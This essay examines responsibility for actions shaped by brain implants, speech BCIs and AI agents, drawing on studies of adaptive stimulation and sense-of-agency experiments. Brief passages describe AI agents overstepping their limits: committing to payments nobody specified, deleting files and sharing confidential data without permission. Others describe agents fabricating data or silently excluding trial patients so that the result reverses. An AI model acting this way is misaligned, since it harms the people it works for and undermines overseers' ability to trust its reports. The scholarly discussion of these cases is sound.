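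At least one patient felt he had less control with adaptive stimulation. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a man with Parkinson's disease writes that his device kept dropping to its minimum current during the day because it failed to pick up a strong enough beta signal. His speech slurred, he shuffled and froze more often, and he fell several times. He could no longer make small adjustments himself, as he had with continuous stimulation, so he switched back. If he had knocked someone over in one of those falls, it would have been much like an accident with a badly calibrated robot arm, because he wanted to walk steadily and the device failed to help him do so.

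Doctors already use implants that interrupt epileptic seizures. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* reports that the frequency of patients' seizures fell by about 44% after one year and about 75% by the ninth year.

Psychiatric implants are at a much earlier stage. *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a 2026 review, describes a patient with severe depression whose symptoms coincided with a particular pattern of activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Whenever the pattern appeared, the implant stimulated a different region, the ventral striatum and the fibres beside it. The depression lifted quickly and did not return. Here the change in mood is the purpose of the treatment. But this is only one patient, and *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found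 only five studies of such implants, none with more than five participants. A trial described in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* is comparing stimulation triggered by brain signals with stimulation at fixed intervals, without telling patients which they are getting. The results should help show whether responding to brain signals adds any benefit.

### When the wish itself changes

In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman with depression, patient X, who agrees to have a self-learning stimulator implanted. Her doctors tell her it will steady her mood by acting on her serotonin system, as antidepressants do. Months later, the algorithm detects the start of a depressive episode and begins to stimulate her dopamine reward circuits instead. The episode passes, but X becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to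 control herself.

The Parkinson's device that Busch and colleagues used could not change its strategy like this, since it only varied the strength of the pulses between fixed limits. But a stronger current spreads further through the brain, so even a simple device might affect circuits its designers did not mean it to reach.

Suppose X, while euphoric, drives home far too fast and injures a cyclist. She wanted to speed, decided to, and knew what she was doing. If we ask only whether the act matched her intention, she is as much to blame as any other speeding driver. But the stimulation may have given her the desire to speed and weakened her ability to resist it.

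The speeding still seems to be X's own action. Her intention moved her foot in the ordinary way, unlike the nervous gunman's, and anything unusual happened before she formed it. Tesink and colleagues mention, but don't settle, the objection that an intention produced by a machine can't cause an action in the way Davidson's theory requires. It is better to accept that she acted and ask how much she is to blame.

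The source of a wish doesn't settle that either, because hunger, coffee and a sleepless night all change what people want. Stimulation can even make actions more fully a person's own. If depression had kept X from visiting her sister for a year and she went once the implant was working, we would not credit the visit to the implant.

Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control is more useful here. It requires that a decision come from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. If X would have braked for a police car, she could still respond to some reasons, and she deserves at least some blame. If she was so euphoric that no danger could have made her brake, she has a strong excuse. It is harder to say whether the process was her own, because the device was influencing it all along.

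### One agent or two?

Some philosophers approach this question by asking whether the device is itself an agent. Kellmeyer and colleagues argued in 2016 that a stimulator can meet the criteria for moral agency if its learning algorithm is so complex that even its engineers can't predict what it will do. Unpredictability seems a weak reason, since the weather is also unpredictable. The device's ability to adapt to the brain also seems a weak reason, because adjusting a current is very different from considering whether one ought to adjust it.

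Tesink and colleagues assume a less demanding kind of moral agency, based on the work of Floridi and Sanders. It requires only that a system acts without outside control, interacts with its surroundings and adapts. A system can have this kind of agency without being conscious or being to blame for anything.

They need the assumption because they want to know whether a device can violate a person's rights over their own mind, such as a right to mental integrity. People normally hold such rights against other agents, so if flashes of lightning give someone a seizure, nobody has violated their rights. Tesink and colleagues doubt that either the designer or the doctor violates X's rights, because the designer loses control as the algorithm learns and the doctor doesn't choose each burst of stimulation. They compare a doctor who could turn the device off to a nurse who could stop a surgeon from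 performing an operation the patient never agreed to. The nurse may be complicit, but the surgeon violates the patient's rights.

Whether the device can take the surgeon's place depends, in their view, on how it is related to the patient.

| Relation between X and her device | How to understand her euphoria | Can the device violate her rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate agents | Another agent interfered with her mind | Yes, if she had not consented to it |
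| One agent | It resembles a memory that comes to her unbidden | No, since rights hold against others |
| Hybrid: sometimes separate, sometimes one | It depends on whether they were acting together at the time | Sometimes, but it may be hard to tell when |

The one-agent view is most plausible when a device helps produce so many of a person's thoughts and wishes that nobody can separate its contribution from theirs. Tesink and colleagues cite Glannon, who argues that sharing control with an implant is not fundamentally different from sharing it with the unconscious processes of one's own brain. On the hybrid view, patient and device are like people who act together. But people who act together usually need to know something of what each other intends, and X does not know what her device is about to do.

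Tesink and colleagues leave responsibility for later work, on the grounds that one can recognise and stop a violation before deciding whom to blame. Their categories would not settle X's responsibility for the crash. If she and the device are one agent, she could still have an excuse, just as someone would if a brain tumour made them reckless, even though the tumour is part of their body. If they are two agents, she could still be to blame, just as she would be if a friend had talked her into speeding. On either view, we need to know what she could control and foresee.

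The number of agents could matter more for the doctor. Tesink and colleagues argue that if the device is a separate agent, a doctor who knowingly lets it continue may be complicit in a violation of X's rights. If it is part of X, there is no other wrongdoer to be complicit with. But they allow that the doctor could still be negligent, which seems serious even without complicity. The one-agent view doesn't protect the manufacturer either, because the people who programmed the device are still separate from X even if the device became part of X.

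Goering and colleagues (2017) instead treat agency as relational. In later work quoted by Tesink and colleagues, they point out that people often depend on others to recognise what they intend and to help them do it. A stimulator might be another such helper. On this view, X's control over her life depends partly on whether her husband tells her that she has been driving recklessly and whether her clinic takes his call seriously. This explains well why people around a patient can share responsibility for what happens, but it is less useful for deciding when a helper has begun to take over.

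*Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies* replies to Goering and colleagues that the concepts of agency and identity need to be clearer, and that similar issues will arise with devices outside neuroscience. For example, an automatic insulin pump never touches a driver's brain, but if it gives him too much insulin, he may become confused and crash. To judge him, we would ask whether he had felt the warning signs and could have pulled over. We can ask the same about X without first deciding how many agents were in the car.

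### Passive BCIs and borrowed intentions

A device may also influence what people intend without stimulating the brain. In 2016 Zander and colleagues demonstrated a passive BCI that steered a cursor by detecting whether its movements matched what viewers expected, so the viewers didn't have to give commands.

Some philosophers argue that such systems can create intentions as well as read them. They start from the idea that the brain prepares several courses of action at once and discards most of them before the person becomes aware of them. A passive BCI might detect one of these and carry it out, or bring it to the person's attention. The person might then invent a reason for it. More worryingly, they might form a real intention that they would never have had without the machine, and feel completely in control.

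The cursor experiment supports only the first half of this. It shows that a machine can use reactions people did not mean to send, but the cursor followed expectations the viewers already had. Advertisements and the smell of bread also plant intentions, but a passive BCI's suggestion would come from the person's own brain activity, which may make it especially hard to recognise as a suggestion.

Suppose the man with the robot arm has a passive BCI that detects signs of thirst. The arm starts towards the kettle, he notices, thinks tea would be nice and lets it carry on. He has now adopted a movement he didn't start. If he had time to consider where his carer was standing and could have stopped the arm, he is responsible for letting it continue. If the whole movement took a second, his approval came too late to make a difference. Experiments can test how well people can tell whether they caused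 a movement, but feeling in control wouldn't show that he could have stopped it.

### What patients and clinicians report

Some psychiatric patients receive deep brain stimulation (DBS) to change what they feel like doing. *Effective Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Requires Clinical Expertise* examined how clinicians judge whether DBS is working for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). They adjust the settings gradually until the patient's behaviour and emotions begin to shift and the patient engages more actively with the world. Interviews with 18 OCD patients, and in another project with nine OCD patients and six patients with depression, are consistent with this.

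Not all patients welcome the changes. In the commentary *What Neuroscience and Neurophilosophy Can Tell Us*, Northoff notes that Gilbert and colleagues found that some Parkinson's patients felt estranged from themselves after DBS. But DBS need not be the cause of a patient's distress about who they are. In *Paradoxical Neuroethical Crisis of Agency and Identity*, Carr (2022) describes a man over 60 who had lived with DBS for OCD for 15 years with few side effects. He had a crisis about his agency and identity, but Carr traces it to his relationships, in particular to a spouse who blamed him for needing the device. This fits the relational view well, although it is only one case.

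The evidence comes from small groups of patients who describe changes in themselves and cannot know how they would have felt without the implant. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also alter mood and impulse control. The accounts concern feelings and motivation, not harm to other people, so they are little help in judging how much blame a patient like X would deserve. In the clinicians' study, a person also chose each new setting and watched its effects, whereas an adaptive device can change the current many times a day while nobody is watching.

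### Does agreeing to the implant mean answering for what follows?

Agreeing to the implant did not by itself make X responsible for whatever it led her to do. Consent mainly gives other people permission, so hers means that her surgeon did not wrong her by operating. A patient who agrees to an anaesthetic and insults a nurse while waking up isn't to blame for the insult.

X's permission also had limits. Tesink and colleagues compare her device to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, notices some spots that pose no threat to life, and performs a second procedure without asking. X likewise did not agree to have her reward circuits stimulated. They think her general agreement to an adaptive device can't cover every strategy it might arrive at. But they also point out that a device that has to stop a seizure can't wait for a doctor's approval. Developers could avoid some of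 this difficulty by fixing in advance which circuits the device may stimulate and how strongly, so the patient knows what she is agreeing to.

An earlier decision can still make someone responsible for a later act, as it did for the driver with epilepsy. Rainey (2024), in *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, tests this with an imaginary collision about forty years from now. Smith and Jones were both wearing stimulators sold to improve concentration. Smith says his device proves he was taking extra care. Jones says his was controlling his brain, so he was not fully in control of his driving. The more the manufacturer insists that its product works, the more it supports Jones's argument.

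Rainey argues that once the users had switched their devices on, they underwent the stimulation and no longer shared control over it. Rainey thinks that whether switching the devices on makes them responsible for what followed depends largely on what they could foresee. That seems right, and it counts against both drivers. Smith's device shows that he meant to concentrate, not that he watched the road. If Jones believed that his device would take away his control, he should not have driven with it on. Either driver would have a better excuse if the manufacturer had misled him about what the device did.

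X has a better excuse than Jones, because she needed her device and nobody had warned her that it might make her reckless. Whether a court would accept it is a separate question. But if she recovers from the first episode, learns what happened and drives again without telling her clinic, she knowingly takes a risk with other people's lives.

This assumes that she can tell something is wrong. The man in Tomorrow Edition noticed his device failing because he felt worse, which gave him every reason to act, but X feels wonderful. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* observes that older stimulators were adjusted using the patient's own assessment, whereas closed-loop devices use brain signals. In X's case, both may miss the problem. She has no wish to complain, and the signal her device follows may show only that the depression has gone. A Parkinson's device that tracks beta activity would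 be no better at detecting the problem, since beta activity has only a limited and inconsistent relationship with mood, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues.

The duty to notice should therefore fall mainly on the people whose judgement the device can't alter. A clinic could ask a relative how the patient has been behaving, and a manufacturer could limit how far the stimulation can change before someone examines the patient. If they knew the device could cause euphoria and took neither precaution, they would deserve more of the blame for the cyclist's injuries than X does.

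## Who answers for words and work that an AI completes?

A device can also change what a person seems to have said. When the language model in a speech BCI predicts the wrong words, the sentence is usually still fluent, so the listener has no reason to doubt that the speaker meant it. People who let an AI finish their emails or run their errands face a similar problem, though they usually have more time to check the result and could manage without the help.

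### From brain signals to sentences

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a BCI that a man with ALS used at home for nearly two years. Electrodes in his speech motor cortex record activity while he tries to speak. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses this activity to estimate the probability of each of the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of American English. A language model uses these estimates to find the most likely words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and a larger model re-ranks the best candidates when he finishes the sentence.

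The calculation follows Bayes' rule, as the robot arm's guess about the kettle did:

P(words | signals) ∝ P(signals | words) × P(words)

Here the language model supplies the prior, P(words). In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, the researchers built their first language model from a large collection of web text, so its prior reflected what people write online rather than what the user tends to say.

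Suppose a friend tells a woman with a speech BCI that the church roof is leaking, and she tries to answer "I'll pray for it". Based on her brain signals, the probability is 0.6 for "pray" and 0.4 for "pay", but the language model assigns 0.1 to "pray" and 0.9 to "pay". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "pray" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "pay", so the combined probability of "pay" is 0.36 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.86. A device that picks the most probable word will tell the friend "I'll pay for it".

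This guess is sensible because, if the probabilities are right, 86 of every 100 people who produced these signals in this context would have meant "pay". But the errors will fall mostly on people who want to say something unusual. For the model to choose "pray", the signals would have to favour it by more than nine to one.

Engineers can reduce the model's influence, typically by raising the prior to a power λ between 0 and 1. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) found that a λ of 0.5 worked best in its tests, and that the best value fell as the decoder combined more brain responses to the same word. In the roof example, a λ of 0.5 lowers the probability of "pay" to 0.67, and "pray" wins only if λ is below about 0.18. So λ does much the same job as α does for a robot arm. Somebody has to choose it, and the user may not know it exists.

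Giving the language model a low weight can reduce accuracy. In a test of a Mandarin speech BCI, *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports that the device got 61.5% of characters right from brain signals alone and 73.1% with a simple language model. This is a net gain, so it doesn't show how many correct characters the model replaced with wrong ones. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, warn that fluent output may go beyond what the neural signal supports. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* includes the reply from defenders of language models that users would get even less of their meaning across without them. Both points are right, because a language model gives users more control over what they say on average but takes it away in particular sentences.

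### What two years at home show

The man with ALS used the BCI to communicate nearly two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. His alternatives, a head-controlled mouse and people who had learned to interpret his remaining speech, each gave him fewer than seven words a minute. In formal tests, in which he repeated sentences from a screen, the BCI got more than 99% of the words right.

He rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct, a figure that combines three groups. The BCI got 53.3% of the sentences completely right at the first attempt, and he corrected another 12.9% himself. A further 26.1% were "mostly correct", which for him meant that roughly two thirds or more of the words were right. One of these was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

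He reached the 99% accuracy when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. Over time he switched to mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring, but accuracy in tests of silent speech was 96.5%. His sentences at home averaged about 11 words, so at that accuracy nearly a third of them would contain at least one error if the errors were spread evenly. The tests also gave him the exact words to say, whereas in conversation people often start a sentence without knowing how it will end.

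All this is weak evidence about unintended speech. He rated each sentence against what he had tried to say, and nobody else could check. The ratings don't distinguish a misread sentence from words that appeared when he wasn't trying to speak. They also leave out whatever he communicated in "privacy mode", which stopped the system from saving data. But he decided whether a synthetic voice would read a sentence out, so a wrong word could appear on his screen without being spoken aloud.

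The decoder ran all the time and detected attempts to speak without a separate command, so words could appear when the user had not meant to produce them. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* notes that hearing speech activates some of the same brain areas as producing it, so a BCI might pick up what somebody else has just said. It might also pick up private thoughts, since *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes a network trained to find phonemes in the activity that inner speech evokes. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, argue that ethical assessments of speech BCIs should consider whether the signals carry "communicative intent". A passing thought may lack this intent, which normally accompanies an attempt to move one's lips.

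### Hazy intentions

In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) distinguish two senses in which a speech BCI can be accurate. It is technically accurate if each stage faithfully represents the one before, from neural activity to recording to sound. It is semantically accurate if the output means what the user wanted to say. Technical accuracy doesn't guarantee semantic accuracy, because a language model adds information that wasn't in the signal.

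Semantic accuracy can be hard even to define, because people often begin to speak with what Maslen and Rainey call a "hazy" intention. A woman may know that she wants to agree with her friend but find the words only as she says them. If her BCI produces "I completely agree", there may be no fact about whether she meant "completely". The man reaching across the table, by contrast, wanted either the mug or the kettle, so we can compare what he wanted with what the arm took.

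Users with hazy intentions are also easy to influence. People partly find out what they think by hearing themselves say it, so a device could supply an opinion that the user then takes for her own. She might accept a near miss by saying "Yes, I guess that's what I meant". In the home study, researchers trained later versions of the decoder on sentences that the man had confirmed as correct, so accepting near misses would have trained it to repeat them. They had asked him to reject even small errors, such as "cat" for "cats".

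Maslen and Rainey conclude that users of speech BCIs need more control over the process than users of robot arms do. Someone in a wheelchair may not care which route it takes across the room, but the wording of speech is often essential, as in a joke or a letter of condolence. It matters less in a request to turn on the air conditioning.

Their main proposal is a test for when an utterance is the user's own. She owns it if, on reflection and knowing that the device helped shape it, she would endorse it as fitting her values and beliefs, or could give other reasons for endorsing it. Word-for-word accuracy isn't necessary, because the device might put her view better than she would have. It also isn't sufficient, because the device might accurately voice an intrusive thought that she rejects.

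Her responsibility depends on what she controlled and could foresee. Maslen and Rainey think that if she knows the device sometimes changes her words and lets it speak unchecked, she may be to blame for carelessly producing a hurtful sentence, but not for its content, because she was not expressing contempt.

This test can also count a sentence as a person's own when she chose not to say it. Suppose the woman thinks her visitor is a bore and has decided to keep this to herself, but her BCI says it aloud. She would endorse the sentence as true, so on this test she owns it. But she chose not to say it, and much of what is wrong with an insult lies in choosing to say it.

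The test is hard to apply in practice because other people mostly have to take the user's word for what she would endorse. Someone who meant an insult could blame the language model. A log would help in the roof case, since it would show that the signals favoured "pray". It would help much less with the remark about the visitor, because the signals would match the words whether or not she had meant to say them.

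### A promise that nobody made

*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes moral responsibility for synthetic speech as an open question. It suggests considering the neural evidence for the content, how much of it the software generated, and whether the user had a real chance to confirm or veto the result. These three factors help settle what the woman owes her friend after "I'll pay for it".

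She did not promise, because she never meant to commit herself. The language model did not promise either, so nobody made the promise that the friend heard. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, reports an argument by van Woudenberg and colleagues that a system such as ChatGPT cannot promise or assert anything in the sense needed for responsibility, because it cannot take on the obligation.

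The woman doesn't have to pay for the roof, but she has to correct the mistake as soon as she notices it. If she notices and says nothing while her friend hires a roofer, she has let the friend rely on her, and she can't fairly blame the device afterwards. If she could not have noticed, she still owes an explanation, much as Kiener's lorry driver does.

It is harder to say what she owes if she could have checked and didn't. Maslen and Rainey compare a speech BCI with predictive text. Someone who is texting sees the words, can reject a suggestion and has to press "send". Maslen and Rainey expected continuous BCI speech to have no such drafting stage. The home system did have one, because the sentence appeared on the screen before the voice could read it. It is fair to expect a user of such a system to read a sentence about money before playing it, but not to check every remark, since conversation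 moves quickly. A confirmation step can stop an unwanted sentence, but *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that it takes time and can interrupt the speaker's turn.

An insult is easier to repair than a promise, because most of an insult's harm comes from believing the speaker meant it. If the BCI picked the wrong word, a quick, credible denial removes much of the offence. If it voiced a real thought, she cannot honestly deny it, but she can say that she did not mean to say it and is sorry it hurt.

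Errors matter most when someone uses a speech BCI to agree to or refuse medical treatment. "I want to start" and "I want to stop" are both ordinary sentences, and a language model that assigns a higher probability to one could output the wrong sentence when the signal is weak. Maslen and Rainey accept that procedures for important decisions may need a stricter standard than their test of ownership. Doctors should ask the question again in different words, even if the first answer sounded clear, because doing so takes little effort.

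### Writing with an AI

Someone who writes with a language model can usually review a draft before sharing it, unlike someone speaking in a conversation. But the model may contribute far more than a single word, which makes it less clear whether the person is the author at all.

Moruzzi argues that copyright law already treats authorship as a status for those who can bear responsibility. An author must have intended to make that kind of work, guided how it took shape, and expressed a view that others can attribute to them and challenge. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court relied on the rule that authors must be human when it upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose applicant named an AI system as its only author. Moruzzi reads that rule as a stand-in for these three capacities, which nobody has shown current systems to have, though a future machine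 might in principle have them.

Moruzzi discusses two older cases that show how much guidance the law expects. In one, a man counted as the author of a map a printer had drawn, because he had directed the work in specific detail. In the other, the court did not recognise a promoter as an author when he had given an independent animator a general brief and kept the right to approve the result.

By this standard, someone who plans a eulogy, has a model draft it and then rewrites it is probably the author. Someone who types "write a eulogy for my father" and takes the first result probably isn't, and neither is the model. Moruzzi calls this an "authorship gap" and would leave such texts in the public domain. The threshold for authorship lies somewhere between a single click and control over every detail, and Moruzzi admits that the theory doesn't define it precisely.

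Authorship matters more for deciding who deserves credit than for deciding who is responsible, so an authorship gap need not create a responsibility gap. Suppose the one-click eulogy includes an invented story that humiliates the widow, and the son reads it out at the funeral. He may not be its author, but he chose to read it and could have checked it first. He owes her an apology, and if he never looked at the text beforehand, he is also to blame for that.

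### Acting on a brief

AI agents take this further, because they plan and carry out a task, using whatever tools they have, without a person directing each step. Suppose the church treasurer tells one to "get the roof fixed before winter". It collects quotes, picks a roofer and writes that the church will pay a third of the price in advance, none of which the treasurer specified.

The treasurer wrote none of these messages, but the roofer has a much stronger claim on her than the friend had on the woman with the BCI. She asked the agent to make arrangements, and arrangements normally involve commitments. If the agent had offered to pay double, she could object that nobody would take her instruction to allow that, but she would still owe the roofer a prompt explanation and perhaps something for wasted work.

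Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, defends the principle that responsibility stays with those who delegate and design, and never passes to the artefact. He compares AI with older stories of artificial servants, such as the Golem of Jewish folklore, a clay protector that people could override. For each case he asks what authority people handed over, how they could interrupt the servant, and where things went wrong. These questions are worth asking about the roof too. But the principle covers both the treasurer and the company that built the agent, and it gives no way to divide responsibility between them.

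Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, describe the delegator's duties in more detail. They argue that scientists who use agents that can review literature, run experiments, analyse data and write papers should oversee the work closely, disclose what the agent did, and answer for the paper after publication, including any correction or retraction. The agent should not be listed as an author, because it isn't a moral agent.

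One objection is that some papers would then have no eligible author, because the agent did nearly everything. Resnik and colleagues reply that the humans should contribute more from the beginning. Failing that, they say, someone could audit the data or repeat an experiment afterwards, though this is less than ideal. Another objection is that close supervision defeats the purpose of an agent. Resnik and colleagues answer that researchers should not sacrifice rigour and accountability for speed, and point out that agents have deleted files and shared confidential information without permission.

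The most serious objection is about fairness. Universities don't usually hold a senior scientist fully responsible when a student fabricates data, so why should the scientist take all the blame when an AI agent does? Resnik and colleagues reply that otherwise no one would be responsible, which they find morally indefensible. But wanting someone to blame doesn't show that anyone deserves it. When an agent fabricates data, there may be no one who deserves the share of the blame that would have gone to a student.

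Their better argument is that using AI in research without reviewing its output is reckless, and US rules allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness even without intent. On this view, scientists are to blame for something they did control. A scientist who reviewed the work properly and still missed an error is not necessarily to blame, but she must correct the paper because she took the credit and decided how much to delegate.

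### When nobody can trace the contribution

Oversight of this kind assumes that people know which decisions the AI made. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) doubts that they can always tell. A person may write every sentence of a report while an AI determines its central angle, or an AI may write most of it while following the person's plan. Ye calls the blurring of the person's and the AI's contributions "contribution dissolution". Ye cites a study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that AI may have little influence on people's overall goals but more on small decisions that they don't always notice. Someone can therefore sincerely say that the work is theirs and be wrong about parts of it.

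Ye thinks the real danger is an "unowned judgment", one that affects important work but that nobody is prepared to stand behind. In peer review, for example, a reviewer who uses AI to polish their own independent assessment can defend every criticism, but one who pastes in a model's objections may not understand them, even though the review is formally theirs. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. Ye objects that detecting AI use doesn't show which judgments a reviewer handed over.

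People who expect to lose credit by disclosing their use of AI have a reason to hide it. In interviews with staff at Chinese newsrooms, Xiao and colleagues found that journalists often used AI for drafting and translation but were reluctant to tell coworkers, who might think them lazy. When people hide their use of AI, even the evidence that could have been collected is lost.

Ye proposes "ownership checkpoints", in which an institution lists the judgments that matter most, such as a reviewer's final recommendation, and requires someone to understand, endorse and take responsibility for each. This resembles Maslen and Rainey's test of ownership but is stricter, because the person must also be able to defend the judgment and correct it if it is wrong. A model may have suggested the judgment first, as long as the person has since made it their own.

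Checkpoints should work well for judgments that people can list in advance, but they are less useful for small decisions that nobody noticed. Suppose an agent analysing a drug trial excludes 11 patients as outliers, which reverses the result, and the exclusion is one of several hundred steps in its log. Moruzzi's account implies that the scientist may not be the author of that part of the analysis. On Ye's view, nobody owned the judgment. Resnik and colleagues would still make the scientist answer for it. These positions are compatible, and together they describe the case well. Whether she is also to blame depends on how carefully she looked and on whether it was reasonable to use an agent that makes more decisions than she can check. Even a complete record of what happened would not establish whether she should have found the exclusion in time.

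### Time, choice and dependence

Judging the woman with the speech BCI by the standards that suit the scientist would be unfair, partly because she has much less time to check the output. The scientist can spend a week on the agent's analysis before she submits the paper. In the home study, the later decoder typically took about 1.8 seconds to finalise a sentence, and more than five seconds for one of 20 words or more. The other person had to wait through that and any checking and correcting.

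The scientist also has more choice than the man in the home study. She can try another agent, or give this one only the tasks she can verify. He had electrodes in his brain and one research system that worked with them. He could adjust some of its settings, including a profanity filter, but he could not realistically switch to another product.

He also depended far more on his BCI. Without it, he would have gone from 56 words a minute to fewer than seven, while most people who turn off a writing assistant lose some time and polish. Resnik and colleagues warn that heavy use of AI can erode people's skills, so this difference may shrink. A scientist who has forgotten how to analyse data can no longer check an agent's analysis, but she could have foreseen losing the skill and kept in practice.

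Rainey and colleagues made a similar allowance for Nina, who needs her BCI-controlled wheelchair, and that allowance also applies to speech. Listeners should readily accept a correction from someone who speaks through a BCI, and should hesitate to hold her to a surprising sentence she hasn't confirmed. The manufacturer should take on more of the work of preventing errors, for example by marking words that came mainly from the language model. The treasurer could have read the message before it went out, so she can't ask the roofer for the same patience.

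## How do users and onlookers assign credit and blame?

After an accident with a shared device, people usually start with what the user says. If the man in the kettle case says "I didn't do that", or apologises, his carer will probably take it seriously. Psychologists have tested how far such reports can be trusted, mostly by altering what a device does and asking users whether they felt in control. Others have described accidents to onlookers and asked whom they blame.

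### Ratings and felt intervals

The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people after each movement whether they agree with a statement such as "I felt as if I was controlling the cursor". They answer yes or no, or rate their agreement on a scale. The answers are easy to interpret, but people may reason their way to an answer instead of reporting what they felt, or say what they think the experimenter wants to hear.

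Another method infers people's sense of agency from how they perceive time. Someone presses a key, a tone follows a fraction of a second later, and they estimate the gap. The gap seems shorter when people press the key voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, makes the finger move (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021, *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*). Researchers therefore treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

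Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, warns that the interval may also shrink for other reasons, such as a predictable tone. Ratings and intervals often don't correlate, so they may not measure the same thing.

### Claiming and disowning a cursor's movements

People can feel in control of a device that does not respond to them. Vlek, van Acken and colleagues explored this illusion in two pilot experiments in *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency*. *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, by van Acken, Haselager and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants believed that a BCI was turning their imagined movements into the gestures of a virtual hand. The researchers had programmed the gestures in advance, so any control they felt was illusory.

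In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) measured how often this happens. They asked 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. Each person first trained until an EEG decoder read their imagery correctly more than 75% of the time. The researchers then delayed the cursor's response by up to 3.75 seconds. For eight of the participants, they also reversed its direction on half of the main trials.

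When the cursor moved the right way, participants said they had felt in control on 84% of trials without added delay and 58% with the longest delay. When it moved the wrong way, they said so on 20% to 34% of trials, depending on the delay. Delays of up to a second made no measurable difference, although a delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken people's feeling of control over their own bodily movements.

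On some trials, the cursor moved at random, regardless of the participant's brain activity. Participants still claimed control 39% of the time on average, with large differences between individuals. They tended to claim control when the cursor went where they had been told to send it. When it moved that way about 65% of the time, they were as likely to claim control as not.

On the reversed trials, the cursor responded to people's brain activity but went right when they imagined left, and they usually disowned the movement. They had some reason to, since they could not make the cursor go where they wanted, and the instructions did not allow them to compensate by imagining the other hand. If the decoder misread them on a reversed trial, the misreading and the reversal cancelled out, and the cursor went the way they intended. Participants then often felt in control. After accounting for what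 people saw, Evans and colleagues found that the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in their answers.

A copilot also corrects movements so that they reach the user's goal. If it guesses the goal correctly, the user may feel in control of a movement that the machine mostly produced. *Mine Works Better* describes a similar effect in a study by Alimardani and colleagues. Adding fake successes, so that a robot seemed to obey 90% of the time instead of 80%, raised people's sense of agency from 3.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. In other experiments, flattering feedback helped people who had been doing badly but made good users perform worse, so an illusion of control may reduce a skilled user's real control.

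### Robotic hands and broken vases

In Caspar and colleagues' first study, 27 people pressed a key with their own finger and then with a robotic hand, which moved when they imagined moving their right hand. On average, the interval between the keypress and the tone that followed felt equally long in both cases. The researchers concluded that people can have a sense of agency without feedback from their muscles.

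Although the averages were equal, people's estimates varied less with the actual delay when they used the robotic hand. When the tone came after 100 milliseconds, they estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. With the longest delay, they estimated 624 and 541. This narrower range is what would happen if people were guessing more vaguely with the robotic hand. They also rated their mental fatigue at 6.1 out of 10 after using the robotic hand, compared with 3.1 after using their own. The study had no condition in which the hand moved without people intending it, so we don't know what intervals they would have reported if they had felt no agency at all.

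The ratings are more informative, because participants whose brain activity was decoded more accurately felt more in control, even though nobody told them their scores. The standardised regression coefficient was 0.44 in the first study and 0.30 in a second study of 30 new people. The robotic hand followed the decoder, so a better decoder produced movements that visibly matched what the person wanted. The 0.07% that Evans and colleagues reported does not necessarily conflict with this, because they had deliberately broken that link. Users can apparently judge a decoder by its results, but they are easily fooled when something else produces them.

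In the second study, felt intervals also tended to be shorter on trials where people rated their control higher, but the correlation was only −0.11, or about 1% of the variation. The felt interval is therefore almost useless for judging whether a user felt in control of a particular movement, such as the one that tipped the kettle.

All these participants were healthy beginners. Serino and colleagues (2022) tested an experienced user, a man with tetraplegia who had electrodes in his motor cortex. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and reanalyses its data. When the man tried to move his hand, a decoder identified the movement and a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his muscles to carry it out. A virtual hand hid his own. The researchers could make the hand he saw, the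 hand he felt, or both do the opposite of the decoded movement.

The man consistently said that he had generated the movement when both hands did what the decoder had read, and consistently denied it when both did the opposite. When only one hand matched, his answers varied, and which hand it was made little difference. His answers were instead related to the timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex during the half second before the movement. He could therefore claim a movement on one trial and deny making the same kind of movement on another, even though the device had behaved the same way.

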